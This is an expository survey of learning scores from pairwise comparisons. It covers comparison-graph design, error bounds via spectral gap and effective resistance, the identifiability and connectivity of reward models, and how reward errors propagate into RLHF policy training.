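Shah and colleagues asked which graphs are best when there are many items. They judged graphs by the minimax error, the lowest worst-case error that any estimation method can guarantee, and measured error as the sum of the squared errors in the scores. Their results cover the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one. They assume that the true scores lie within a known range.

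With n items and N labels, they prove that no graph or method can bring the total squared error below the order of n²/N. The average squared error per score is therefore at best inversely proportional to the number of labels per item. They also prove that maximum likelihood, restricted to the known range, has a total squared error of at most a constant times n/λ₂, where the Laplacian weights each edge by its number of labels. The Laplacian's eigenvalues add up to 2N, so λ₂ cannot exceed 2N/(n − 1), a limit the complete graph reaches. Any graph whose λ₂ is within a constant factor of this limit therefore achieves the lowest possible error, up to a constant.

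The earlier *Rank Centrality* (2012) had proved upper and lower bounds for randomly chosen pairs that agreed up to factors logarithmic in n. Shah and colleagues removed that discrepancy and classified a range of fixed designs:

| Comparison graph | Order of total squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, star, complete bipartite, constant-degree expander | n²/N | Best possible |
| Hypercube | Between n²/N and n² log n/N | Undecided |
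| Square lattice | Between n²/N and n³/N | Undecided |
| Path, ring, barbell | Between n³/N and n⁴/N | Strictly worse |

In a complete bipartite graph, the items form two groups and annotators compare every item in one with every item in the other. The barbell is the design with two complete groups and one bridge. A constant-degree expander is a graph in which each item has only a few edges, but every group of up to half the items has many edges to the rest. Expanders are the most practical of the good designs. For 1,000 items, the complete graph needs at least 499,500 labels, one per edge, whereas an expander with ten edges per item needs only 5,000. (One label per edge is the minimum to form the graph, not enough for precise scores.)

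The classification treats the range of scores as fixed and ignores constant factors, so the star graph appears among the best even though its estimates are much less accurate when the central item scores far above the others. Bong and Rinaldo later proved an error bound that does not require a limit on the range. Like their condition for a finite estimate, the bound depends on the score gaps between compared items.

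Shah and colleagues also ran simulations with true scores generated in six ways, averaging 40 trials for each result. The complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, while the path and the barbell had the highest. This held even for the true scores that they use in their proof as the hard cases for the complete graph and the star.

They then tested the designs with workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, or the distances between American cities. For each task, they paid 140 workers 20 cents each and randomly assigned them to a path, a barbell, a lattice, an expander or a complete graph, with about 28 workers per design. Each estimate used the answers of five randomly chosen workers. The complete graph did best and the path worst, roughly as the theory predicts. But real judgements may not follow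 the model, and the researchers warn that this can change which design is best.

Further experiments tested whether asking for numbers would be more precise. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate than comparisons derived from numerical answers in six of seven tasks, each with 100 workers. For circles, the rates were 6% for direct comparisons and 17% for derived ones. The exception was rating advertising taglines, where the rates were 44% and 42%. Taglines have no right answer, so the measure there was disagreement among workers. Comparisons were also faster in every task. When the researchers combined the answers of five workers into scores, the average squared error for city distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with numbers. For counting spelling mistakes, the two were about equal, at 0.358 and 0.350.

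In theory, if comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the errors in scores estimated from comparisons and from numerical grades shrink at the same rate as labels accumulate, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each judgement is. Grades need no comparison graph, so when only a few comparisons link two parts of the graph, comparisons could easily lose the advantage of being less noisy.

### From the spectral gap to resistance

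The bounds of Shah and colleagues rely on the spectral gap, so for the path they differ by a factor of n. The researchers conjectured that the true rate is proportional to the trace of L⁺, the sum of its diagonal entries, and proved this for a simpler setting where annotators report a noisy numerical difference. The trace is proportional to the average effective resistance over all pairs.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, came close to proving such a result for ordinary labels. With k labels on every edge, their method estimates each edge's score gap as the logarithm of its win ratio, then fits the scores to these gaps by least squares. They measure error in the strengths (the exponentials of the scores) relative to the strengths' overall size. Treating each edge as a one-unit resistor, they prove that the squared relative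 error is at most of the order of b²·R_max/k, where R_max is the largest resistance and b is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest. No method can do better than the order of R_avg/k, where R_avg is the average resistance.

On some graphs, resistance gives much tighter guarantees than the spectral gap. For a barbell whose two complete groups are joined by a long line, the *Rank Centrality* bound on the relative error grows as n^3.5, while the resistance bound grows as √n. For a square grid, the *Rank Centrality* bound grows as n and the resistance bound is constant, ignoring logarithms. The grid, which Shah and colleagues could not classify, is therefore close to the best possible, at least when the strengths are within a fixed ratio and each edge has many labels. By the same reasoning, the total squared error for the path is of the order of n³/N, the lower of the two earlier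 bounds.

The remaining difference between the upper and lower bounds came partly from treating all edges alike. In *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (2020), the same three researchers give less weight to edges with lopsided results, whose log win ratios are noisier. If an item lost every comparison on an edge, they count half a win for it to keep the logarithm finite. They prove that this method achieves the minimax rate up to a constant, and that the rate is the trace of the pseudoinverse of a weighted Laplacian, divided by k and by the sum of the squared strengths.

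In their simulations on grids and random graphs with 100 or 125 items and strengths from 1 to 20, weighting the edges reduced the error by only a few percent. An eigenvector method, whose known guarantees depended on the spectral gap, did about as well as the others on a three-dimensional grid. Average resistance on such a grid stays constant as the grid grows, while 1/λ₂ grows as n^(2/3), so the similar results suggest that resistance is the better guide to the error. But the eigenvector method did about ten times worse on one graph, which was designed so that much of the evidence about two strong items came through many weak ones.

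Both papers' results are for large k. The 2019 guarantee holds only if k exceeds a multiple of the number of edges that can lie on a route between two items, times a squared logarithm. For a complete graph of ten items, that means more than 45 labels on each of the 45 edges, even if the multiple is 1 and the logarithm is ignored. Preference datasets with one to four labels per pair fall far short of this. The 2020 paper leaves open how many labels are enough.

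### A bound for every pair

Han and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that applies to each pair separately and allows edges with few labels, provided the graph as a whole is well connected. Suppose the true scores stay within a fixed range and λ₂ grows faster than (log n)². Then for large n, with probability at least 1 − 1/n², a unique finite estimate exists and the error in every gap satisfies

error for i and j ≤ C·[√(R_ij·log n) + (log n)²/λ₂],

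where R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j, and C depends only on the range. The first term is the random error derived above, with an allowance for the worst of many pairs. The second covers the error from treating the log-likelihood as a parabola, and it is the same for all pairs.

One earlier bound for general graphs included the ratio of the largest to the smallest degree, so a few heavily compared items could make it useless. Others required graph-dependent quantities to satisfy conditions that are hard to check. The proofs followed an optimisation algorithm step by step from the true scores to the estimate and had to control the accumulated error. Han and colleagues take only one step, to the peak of the parabola, and bound the remaining distance directly. For a graph in which two items each have L labels against every other item, an earlier theorem requires L to grow as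 n⁴(log n)², while Han and colleagues' theorem requires only that L grow faster than (log n)².

A version of this graph, which the researchers found using GPT-6, shows that the second term is sometimes necessary. The first item has a true score of ln 2, the second −ln 2, and all the others zero. Each of the other items provides a route between the first two, so the random error in the estimated gap between them shrinks as n grows. But each route slightly exaggerates the gap on average, by an amount that depends only on L, and averaging more routes doesn't remove this bias. With 2,048 items and 20 labels per edge, the researchers' formula gives a random error of about 0.015 and a bias of about 0.04. The two are equally important at around 200 labels per edge.

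For random designs, the theorem gives the number of comparisons that makes even the worst error shrink towards zero. If every pair of n items has the same probability p of being compared, the first results for sparse designs required np, the average number of comparisons per item, to be at least (log n)³. In 2022, Chen, Gao and Zhang reduced this to a constant times log n for their error bound, although the error shrinks towards zero only if np grows faster than log n. If the probabilities are unequal, Han and colleagues guarantee a finite estimate under a (log n)² condition, which also makes the worst error shrink towards zero. For 1,000 items, log n is about 7, its square 48 and its cube 330, but the theorems don't specify the constants.

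In well-connected graphs with at most one label per pair, the bound can be approximated from the number of comparisons each item has. The resistance between i and j, in units of one label, is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i and d_j are those numbers. For equally good items, the standard error is twice the square root of this sum. It is 0.40 if both items have 50 comparisons. Raising one item's count to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.29, because the other item's term still makes up most of the sum.

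In simulations with random graphs, the largest error fell slowly as the number of items and the comparisons per item grew. Han and colleagues drew true scores from a range of 3 points and made p proportional to 1/√n. With 2,048 items and about 34 comparisons each, the largest error over all pairs averaged 4.08. With 16,384 items and about 96 comparisons each, the average was still 2.31. Typical errors among those 134 million pairs are far smaller, but a procedure that searches for the highest-scoring item will tend to find the large ones. The usual 95% confidence intervals (±1.96 standard errors) contained the true score difference for about 95% of the pairs sampled.

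The intervals were unreliable for heavily compared items. In graphs with 8,192 items, the researchers gave 20 of them many more comparisons than the rest. The average error among those 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but far fewer than 95% of their intervals contained the true gap. The extra comparisons had reduced the random error so much that the bias was no longer negligible relative to it.

They also used the record of professional men's tennis from 1980 to 2024, which has 124,005 matches among 1,076 players, with only 11% of possible pairs having met. They fitted scores to the real matches, treated these as the truth, and simulated new results on the same graph. The standard errors ranged from 0.095 to 0.638. For nine selected pairs, including four pairs that had never played each other, the 95% intervals contained the true gap in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations. Because the simulated results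 follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction, this tests the precision of the estimates, not whether tennis fits the model.

The theorem's bound is conservative for the tennis graph. The graph's weighted spectral gap is about 2, while (log n)² is about 49, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. But in the nine pairs, the error from the parabola was only 2% to 10% of the standard error. Han and colleagues leave open a sharper version of the second term for individual pairs and an exact correction for the bias in heavily compared pairs.

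## What if most responses are never compared?

According to the theory so far, the NVIDIA dataset should be almost useless for scoring new text. Its 40,476 pairs share no responses, so the labels determine at most one score difference per pair and give no score to a response outside the dataset. Giving every response a separate finite score would take roughly 900,000 random comparisons, even if all the responses were equally good.

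But reward models do predict comparisons nobody has made. In an experiment in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), a simple reward model trained on 10,000 pairs ordered 82% of new pairs correctly.

A reward model can score responses that were never compared because it calculates all its scores from shared parameters. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, the conference version of their 2024 paper) traces this idea to a 1973 paper by Springall, which wrote each score as a weighted sum of measured characteristics. Sports analysts do much the same when they rate a new team from its line-up before it has played.

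### Links through shared features

The simplest case is a linear reward, r(x, y) = w·f(x, y). The features f(x, y) are numbers that describe the response y to the prompt x, and w holds one weight per feature. In a language model, the features are usually the network's internal representation of the text. Liu and colleagues list the size of this representation as 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

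The difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is w·d, where w is the weight vector and d = f(x, y) − f(x, y′) is the difference between their features. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then becomes ordinary logistic regression on these feature differences. The unknowns are the weights, and their number doesn't grow with the number of responses. The NVIDIA dataset has almost ten times as many pairs as LLaMA 7B has features.

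Suppose there are only two features, length in hundreds of words and accuracy in points. For a cooking prompt, annotators compare two responses many times. The first is 200 words longer and one point more accurate, and it wins 73% of the time, which means a gap of 1. For a tax prompt, the first response is 100 words longer and two points more accurate, and it wins 88% of the time, a gap of 2. The weights must satisfy

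2·w_length + w_accuracy = 1 and w_length + 2·w_accuracy = 2.

The only solution is a weight of 0 for length and 1 for accuracy. The two pairs share neither a response nor a prompt, but together they determine the reward gap for every possible pair. If one response to a third prompt is 300 words longer than the other response and one point less accurate, the model predicts it will be preferred 27% of the time.

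The reward gap for a new pair is identifiable exactly when its feature difference d is a weighted sum of the feature differences for compared pairs. In the special case where every response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, such a sum exists only if a chain of comparisons links the two responses. For example, if A was compared with B and B with C, the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

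A counterpart of Ford's condition determines whether the fitted weights are finite. They are infinite if some change to the weights would make at least one label more probable and none less probable. Such a change almost always exists when there are at least as many features as pairs, so the fit then depends on a penalty or on stopping early, as it did for separate scores.

### When two features always move together

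Now suppose that in every compared pair, each extra hundred words comes with exactly one extra point of accuracy. Every d is then a multiple of (1, 1), so the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 1, all the rewards below fit equally well.

| Weight on length | Weight on accuracy | Chance that the longer, more accurate response wins | Chance that a shorter, more accurate response wins |
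|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | −1 | 73% | 5% |

The last column shows the four rewards' predictions for a new pair, in which one response is 100 words shorter than the other but one point more accurate. More labels on pairs like the earlier ones would not narrow the range of predictions, and all four rewards would score the same on a test using new pairs from the same source. Labels on pairs where the longer response is less accurate would distinguish the rewards.

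Training still produces specific weights. Each gradient step changes w by a combination of the compared differences, so a model that starts with both weights at zero ends with 0.5 on each. That even split depends on the units. If the developer measures length in tens of words, every d becomes a multiple of (10, 1), and length accounts for 99% of the gap under the same procedure. If the weights don't start at zero, any part of them that the labels don't determine keeps its starting value.

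Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so its biases are likely to persist where the preference labels are uninformative. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama initially favoured words about agency (roughly, getting ahead), while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion (getting along). More preference data shrank the difference, and the source of the data mattered little. In one family of reward models, a striking difference remained after more than 630,000 preferences, but their training also included a term that preserves the language model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

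*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, shows a related effect. Reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, even among models with the same source of training data. Neither result proves that the labels left these directions undetermined, since too few labels or too little training would have the same effect.

### Harmless and harmful freedom

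Some of what the labels leave open doesn't affect the trained policy. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's topic, has the same value for both responses and disappears from d. The labels therefore can't determine its weight, but changing that weight only adds the same constant to all the scores for a prompt, and the constant cancels when a policy is trained. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) excludes such directions from its analysis. When every response has its own score, excluding them amounts to making the scores for each prompt add up to zero.

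Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, leaves the reward underdetermined in the same way. The reward that a trained policy implies for a response is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that can be ignored because it depends only on the prompt.

Other gaps in the data are harmful. Suppose annotators compare refusals only with refusals and full answers only with full answers. A feature that marks refusals then never varies within a pair, so the comparisons can't identify its weight. But the policy has to either refuse or answer each prompt, and the reward model will score both responses even though no label compares a refusal with a full answer.

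*ResponseRank* gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which leaves no basis for comparing a poem with code. This may do little harm when training a policy, because few prompts could be answered with either.

A change to the weights is therefore harmless for a policy if it shifts the rewards of all the responses available for each prompt by the same amount. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state the general principle that a kind of data is sufficient for a given use of a reward if all the rewards that fit unlimited data of that kind give the same result in that use.

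Comparing responses to different prompts would make the per-prompt constants identifiable. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons with 40,000 simulated labels per run, using an existing reward model as the annotator. Across six language models and two datasets, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at choosing among sampled responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

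Mixing prompts probably helped because it made the compared responses differ more in their features, not because of the constants themselves. Labels on responses with similar features carry little information. The advantage was large when the two responses to each prompt were the middle-ranked ones out of ten, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and the worst. The simulated annotator also scored every response on one scale, whereas people may have no stable opinion on whether a good recipe is better than mediocre tax advice.

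### Comparisons of whole sequences

Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips that were many steps long. Raters judged each clip as a whole, but reinforcement learning for a robot typically uses a reward for each step. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of the step-by-step reward such judgements can determine. They consider trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions from a starting state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted, and it serves as the score in the Bradley–Terry model.

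*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why unlimited comparisons of trajectories identify all their returns up to a single constant. The probability that one trajectory is preferred to another determines the difference between their returns.

The rewards for individual steps are not identifiable. Suppose a robot earns 0 for moving from its starting point to a doorway and 10 for moving from the doorway to its goal. Ignoring discounting, rewards of 4 and 6 give the same return. More generally, adding 4 whenever the robot enters the doorway and subtracting 4 whenever it leaves does not change the total for any complete route to the goal. This is called potential shaping. With a discount factor γ, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task.

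Skalse and colleagues prove that trajectory comparisons determine the reward except for the rewards of steps the system can never reach and potential shaping that uses the same potential at every starting state. The proof assumes that raters also compare trajectories with different starting states. If they don't, each starting state can have its own potential, which brings back the per-prompt constants in another form.

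Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, even in a new environment. Rewards for unreachable steps are harmless only while the steps stay unreachable. If developers later put the system in an environment where it can take those steps, the learned reward for them depends mainly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

Raters can provide more information by comparing fragments of trajectories. If they compare all possible fragments, including single steps against empty fragments, the comparisons determine the reward for every possible step exactly, with no free constant. This depends on raters making mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A rater who never erred would reveal only the order of the returns, so unlimited noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than unlimited perfect ones.

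How well comparisons determine the reward also depends on which fragments raters see. If both fragments always have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the comparisons. A maze that subtracts 1 point per step and a maze that adds 1 point per step then produce identical comparisons, although the best policy is to leave quickly in the first and stay inside in the second.

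In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe three settings where comparisons based on summed rewards can fail to identify a reward with the right optimal policies: tasks of variable length, comparisons without noise, and fragments of a single step. They propose that people instead judge how far a fragment departs from the best possible behaviour, and they prove that unlimited preferences of this kind do identify such a reward. In their grid-world task, this assumption also predicted people's choices better. Whether comparisons can identify such a reward therefore depends on how people judge fragments as well as on which pairs they see.

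### A connectivity measure for reward models

In real data, length and accuracy are rarely perfectly correlated. A few pairs separate their effects, so both weights are identifiable, but one combination of the weights is poorly estimated. Pukdee and colleagues propose measuring this weakness with the connectivity degree, which applies to any class of reward functions.

Take two reward functions r₁ and r₂ from the class. Let Δr be the gap that a reward function gives to a pair, and let Q be the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model has to perform well. The connectivity degree is

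λ_conn = the smallest possible value of E[(Δr₁ − Δr₂)²] / Var_Q(r₁ − r₂),

where the numerator is an average over the compared pairs and the denominator is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The smallest value comes from the two reward functions that agree most closely on the compared pairs relative to how much they disagree elsewhere. If λ_conn is zero because two functions agree on every compared pair but not on Q, the data cannot settle which is right. Per-prompt constants don't affect the measure, because adding a constant doesn't change a variance.

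When each response to a single prompt has its own score and Q weights all m responses equally, λ_conn is m times the spectral gap of the comparison graph. Each edge of the graph is weighted by its share of the comparisons. In the earlier example of ten items with 900 labels, λ_conn is 2.2 for the complete graph and 0.11 for the path.

For a linear reward, λ_conn is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2). Σ_P is the average of ddᵀ over the compared pairs, and Σ_Q is the average of ffᵀ over the test responses, after shifting the features to average zero for each prompt. Suppose length and accuracy are uncorrelated among the test responses and each have variance 1, so λ_conn is just the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_P. Suppose also that the responses in every compared pair differ by one unit on both features.

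| Share of pairs where the longer response is less accurate | Eigenvalues of Σ_P | λ_conn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 and 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 and 1 | 1 |

With 10% of such pairs, the weights are identifiable, but the data contain a fifth as much information about their difference as a balanced set would.

Pukdee and colleagues use λ_conn to bound the error of a reward model trained on n labels. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward belongs to the class, and that all scores lie between −B and B. (If the class does not contain the true reward, training approaches the closest reward that it does contain, in a sense explained later.) With probability at least 1 − δ,

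average squared error in the gaps ≤ C / (λ_conn·c_B) · [complexity + M_B·√(log(2/δ)/n)].

The average is over pairs of responses drawn from Q, and C is a constant. The complexity term measures how well the class could fit random labels on the same pairs, so it is larger for more flexible models. M_B is the largest possible loss on one label, and c_B is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), which is the least information a label can carry.

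The proof first bounds how far the fitted model's expected loss can exceed the best possible loss. Because the loss has curvature of at least c_B throughout the allowed range, a small excess loss means a small error in the gaps of the compared pairs. Dividing the bound on that error by λ_conn gives a bound for pairs drawn from Q.

A reward model orders a pair of responses correctly whenever its error in estimating their reward gap is smaller than the true gap. Its guaranteed accuracy is therefore the share of test pairs whose true gap is at least k, minus a term proportional to 1/(k²·λ_conn), with k chosen to maximize the result. The guarantee is stronger when true gaps are larger and connectivity, λ_conn, is higher.

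The bound is loose. It shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, while the squared error for separate scores on a fixed graph shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It is also a worst case over the whole class, and a larger class can only lower λ_conn, because it contains more pairs of functions. The λ_conn of a linear model is therefore an upper limit for any richer model that includes it, so a low value for the linear model means a low value for the network too.

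### Neural networks on fixed features

Sun and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the preference probabilities predicted by a neural network with fixed input features approach the true ones. They assume that the features contain everything that affects the reward and that the preference probabilities vary smoothly with them. The bound on the error, measured by a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks roughly as n^(−a/(a + d)), where d is the number of features and a is larger for smoother rewards.

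This explains why isolated pairs can be enough in principle, but the bound shrinks extremely slowly when there are many features. If a is 4 and there are 10 features, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many labels. With 4,096 features, it takes 2^1025 times as many. Reward models do learn from tens of thousands of labels, so the reward must have much more structure than the theorem assumes. Perhaps it depends on only a few combinations of features.

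The theorem also covers only new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. In the example where length and accuracy always move together, a model could fully meet the theorem's guarantee and still be wrong about every short, accurate response. Connectivity addresses this problem because Q can differ from the training distribution.

### Does connectivity predict accuracy?

Pukdee and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data where they knew the true reward. They used 16 random items as both prompts and responses. A small neural network generated the true scores, which were between −1 and 1. They then trained a network of the same design on simulated comparisons.

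One experiment varied how often each response appeared as the loser, using weights proportional to exp(α × true score), and adjusted the winners so that the true reward stayed the same. Connectivity was highest, at 3.97, when α was −0.5, and it was 3.28 when all responses were equally likely to be the loser. It fell to 0.006 at α = 16 and to 0.033 at α = −16, because nearly all the comparisons were then among a few of the best or a few of the worst responses.

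Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high. That fits a worst-case measure, because the direction the data constrain least may not matter for the reward in question. Connectivity estimates were also noisy at extreme values of α. Repeated estimates varied by up to about 10% for α between −4 and 4, but by 96% at α = −16.

Another experiment used losing responses chosen to maximize connectivity. Connectivity rose at every setting, but accuracy improved only when the gaps in true reward were large. When the gaps were small, even a well-connected set of comparisons left errors big enough to reverse the order of many pairs. Choosing responses this way requires the true reward, so developers could not use the method directly.

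The researchers then took 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and trained a linear reward on each sample, using fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four rewards on the UltraFeedback test set, which a stronger reward model had relabelled. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
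|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worse than the two with high connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions, so pairs in the first two plausibly vary less in the ways that matter for the test. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity helps explain accuracy beyond what gap size explains.

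Four datasets are weak evidence for that. The datasets rank differently by connectivity than by accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity but the second-highest accuracy, and PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. The rank correlation is 0.6, and a random ordering of four datasets would match or exceed that about one time in five. The researchers attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger gaps, but two explanatory factors can account for almost any pattern in four results. The datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and response quality, and UltraFeedback matches the test set in all three, which gives it an advantage.

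The table also differs from the theorem in that it uses the gaps each fitted reward assigns, while the theorem concerns gaps in the true reward. A poorly constrained linear model can produce large gaps just by being overconfident.

The connectivity values are also puzzling. For this experiment, the researchers replaced the variance in the denominator with disagreement on the test pairs, so that connectivity equals 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution. Yet UltraFeedback scored only 0.0009 against its own test set, and SHP scored higher. Sampling error explains some of the shortfall. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, and with 10,000 pairs and purely random features, the estimated smallest eigenvalue of Σ_P would be about 0.13 times its true value. A small test set would lower the ratio further. The values may therefore reflect sample size as much as how well the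 training pairs cover the test pairs.

With values this low, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Average gaps of around 11 mean that c_B is at most about 0.00002, so even without the constant C, the bound allows squared errors in the millions. The UltraFeedback reward still ordered 82% of the pairs correctly, presumably because the directions its training pairs constrain least have little effect on most comparisons. A better test of connectivity would choose different sets of pairs from a single dataset, with the same prompts, annotators and number of labels, and check whether accuracy rises with connectivity.

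## What happens when a policy is trained on an underdetermined reward?

Training a policy on a reward tests the reward more harshly than using it to rank typical pairs of responses. Training favours the highest-scoring responses, including any that score highly only by mistake, and it turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour.

### From a score gap to behaviour

With the usual penalty of strength τ, the earlier formula for the ideal policy implies that, for two responses i and j,

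odds of i over j = starting odds × exp((s_i − s_j)/τ).

The odds that a judge prefers i to j are exp(s_i − s_j), so training multiplies the policy's starting odds of producing i rather than j by the judge's odds raised to the power 1/τ. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) say that standard implementations set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1 the power is 10, so if judges prefer one response to another 60% of the time, training multiplies the odds of producing it rather than the other by about 58.

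The same formula applies to reward gaps that no label supports. In the four-response example, the penalised fit put C ahead of B by 0.90. At τ = 0.1, that gap favours C over B by about 7,800 to 1, although adding the linking labels later made their rewards equal.

This mistake would do little harm, because A scores highest both before and after the linking labels are added. A different starting point for training would do much more harm. The table assumes that the starting model gives each response a 25% chance and that the scores from the linked data are true.

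| Reward used to train the policy | Share of A | Share of C | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Two separate pairs, all scores starting at 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.13 |
| Two separate pairs, C and D starting at 2 | Almost 0% | 98.3% | −0.25 |

The last two rewards fit the original labels equally well, but one of them makes the policy worse than no training at all.

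Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for such changes. The change in true reward on a prompt equals the covariance between each response's true reward and the factor by which training multiplies its probability, taken over the starting model's responses. Training therefore helps only if it tends to make better responses more likely. They also show that the gap between training on a learned reward and training on the true one grows exponentially with the reward error and with 1/τ.

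Training often falls short of the ideal policy. In experiments on safety and summarisation, three common training algorithms gained much less reward than the theory allows for a given distance from the starting model. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit. The odds above describe the ideal policy, so an actual policy may be less extreme.

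### Which errors reach the policy?

Consider a policy that simply maximises the estimated reward, with no penalty. Its true loss, compared with the best policy, has three parts:

1. how much the estimate undervalues the best policy,
2. how much higher the best policy scores than the chosen one under the estimate, which is never above zero because the chosen policy maximises the estimate, and
3. how much the estimate overvalues the chosen policy.

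The loss is therefore at most the error in the estimated gap between the two policies. With a linear reward, that error is the error in the weights multiplied by the difference between the policies' average features. An error in the weight on length does no harm if both policies write equally long responses.

Coverage describes how well the labelled responses represent the directions that matter for the policy. The third part of the loss makes good coverage hard to get. Nobody knows in advance which policy will result from training, and training favours policies whose rewards the estimate exaggerates.

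Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remove the third part by using a pessimistic estimate. They collect all the weights that fit the labels nearly as well as the best fit, find each policy's lowest reward under any of them, and choose the policy whose lowest reward is highest. If the true weights are in the set, this estimate can't overvalue the chosen policy. Only the error for the best policy remains, and with high probability

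loss ≤ constant × √[(f* − v)ᵀ Σ_P⁻¹ (f* − v)] × √[(d + log(1/δ))/n].

Here f* is the best policy's average features, v is a reference point and, as before, Σ_P is the average of ddᵀ over the compared pairs. In the last factor, d is instead the number of features, n is the number of labels and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The constant depends on the range of the scores.

The middle factor measures coverage. When every response to a prompt has its own score, Σ_P is the graph Laplacian divided by n. If v is the feature vector of one response, the square of the coverage factor is n times the effective resistance between that response and the best one, treating each label as a one-unit resistor. The uncertainty in moving a policy from a familiar response to the best one therefore depends on the comparisons that connect them.

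### Where the best fit fails

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which maximum likelihood fails no matter how many labels there are. The case has four responses with two relevant features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the labels compare responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining label compares responses 2 and 3 and is the only one with information about the first feature. Response 2 is one point worse than response 3 but wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy chooses response 1 or 2, losing at least 1 point. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for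 any number of labels divided this way.

A pessimistic estimate with response 3 as the reference avoids the mistake. Response 4 differs from response 3 only in the second feature, and the many labels on responses 1 and 2 determine that feature's weight well. Response 4's advantage over response 3 is therefore the best-supported conclusion, even though nobody has compared response 4 with anything. Responses 1 and 2 depend on the doubtful first weight, so their lowest possible rewards are poor. The loss shrinks as 1/√n.

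However, the result depends heavily on the choice of reference. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests using the most common feature vector in the data, which here belongs to response 2. With many labels, the pessimistic policy would then choose response 1, because it is reliably a little better than response 2, while the case for response 4 depends on a single label. The policy would lose 1 point every time, because pessimism only keeps it close to the responses that the data describe well, and both of those are bad in this example.

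The full method is also impractical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model serves a similar purpose. It is a crude substitute, since it penalizes a well-supported improvement as much as an unsupported one when both require the same change in probabilities.

### Does the usual penalty make pessimism unnecessary?

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that plain maximum likelihood is enough with this penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy for any of them changes a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), so it can't put all its weight on an overrated response that the starting model rarely gives. The number of labels needed for a loss of ε then grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² without the penalty.

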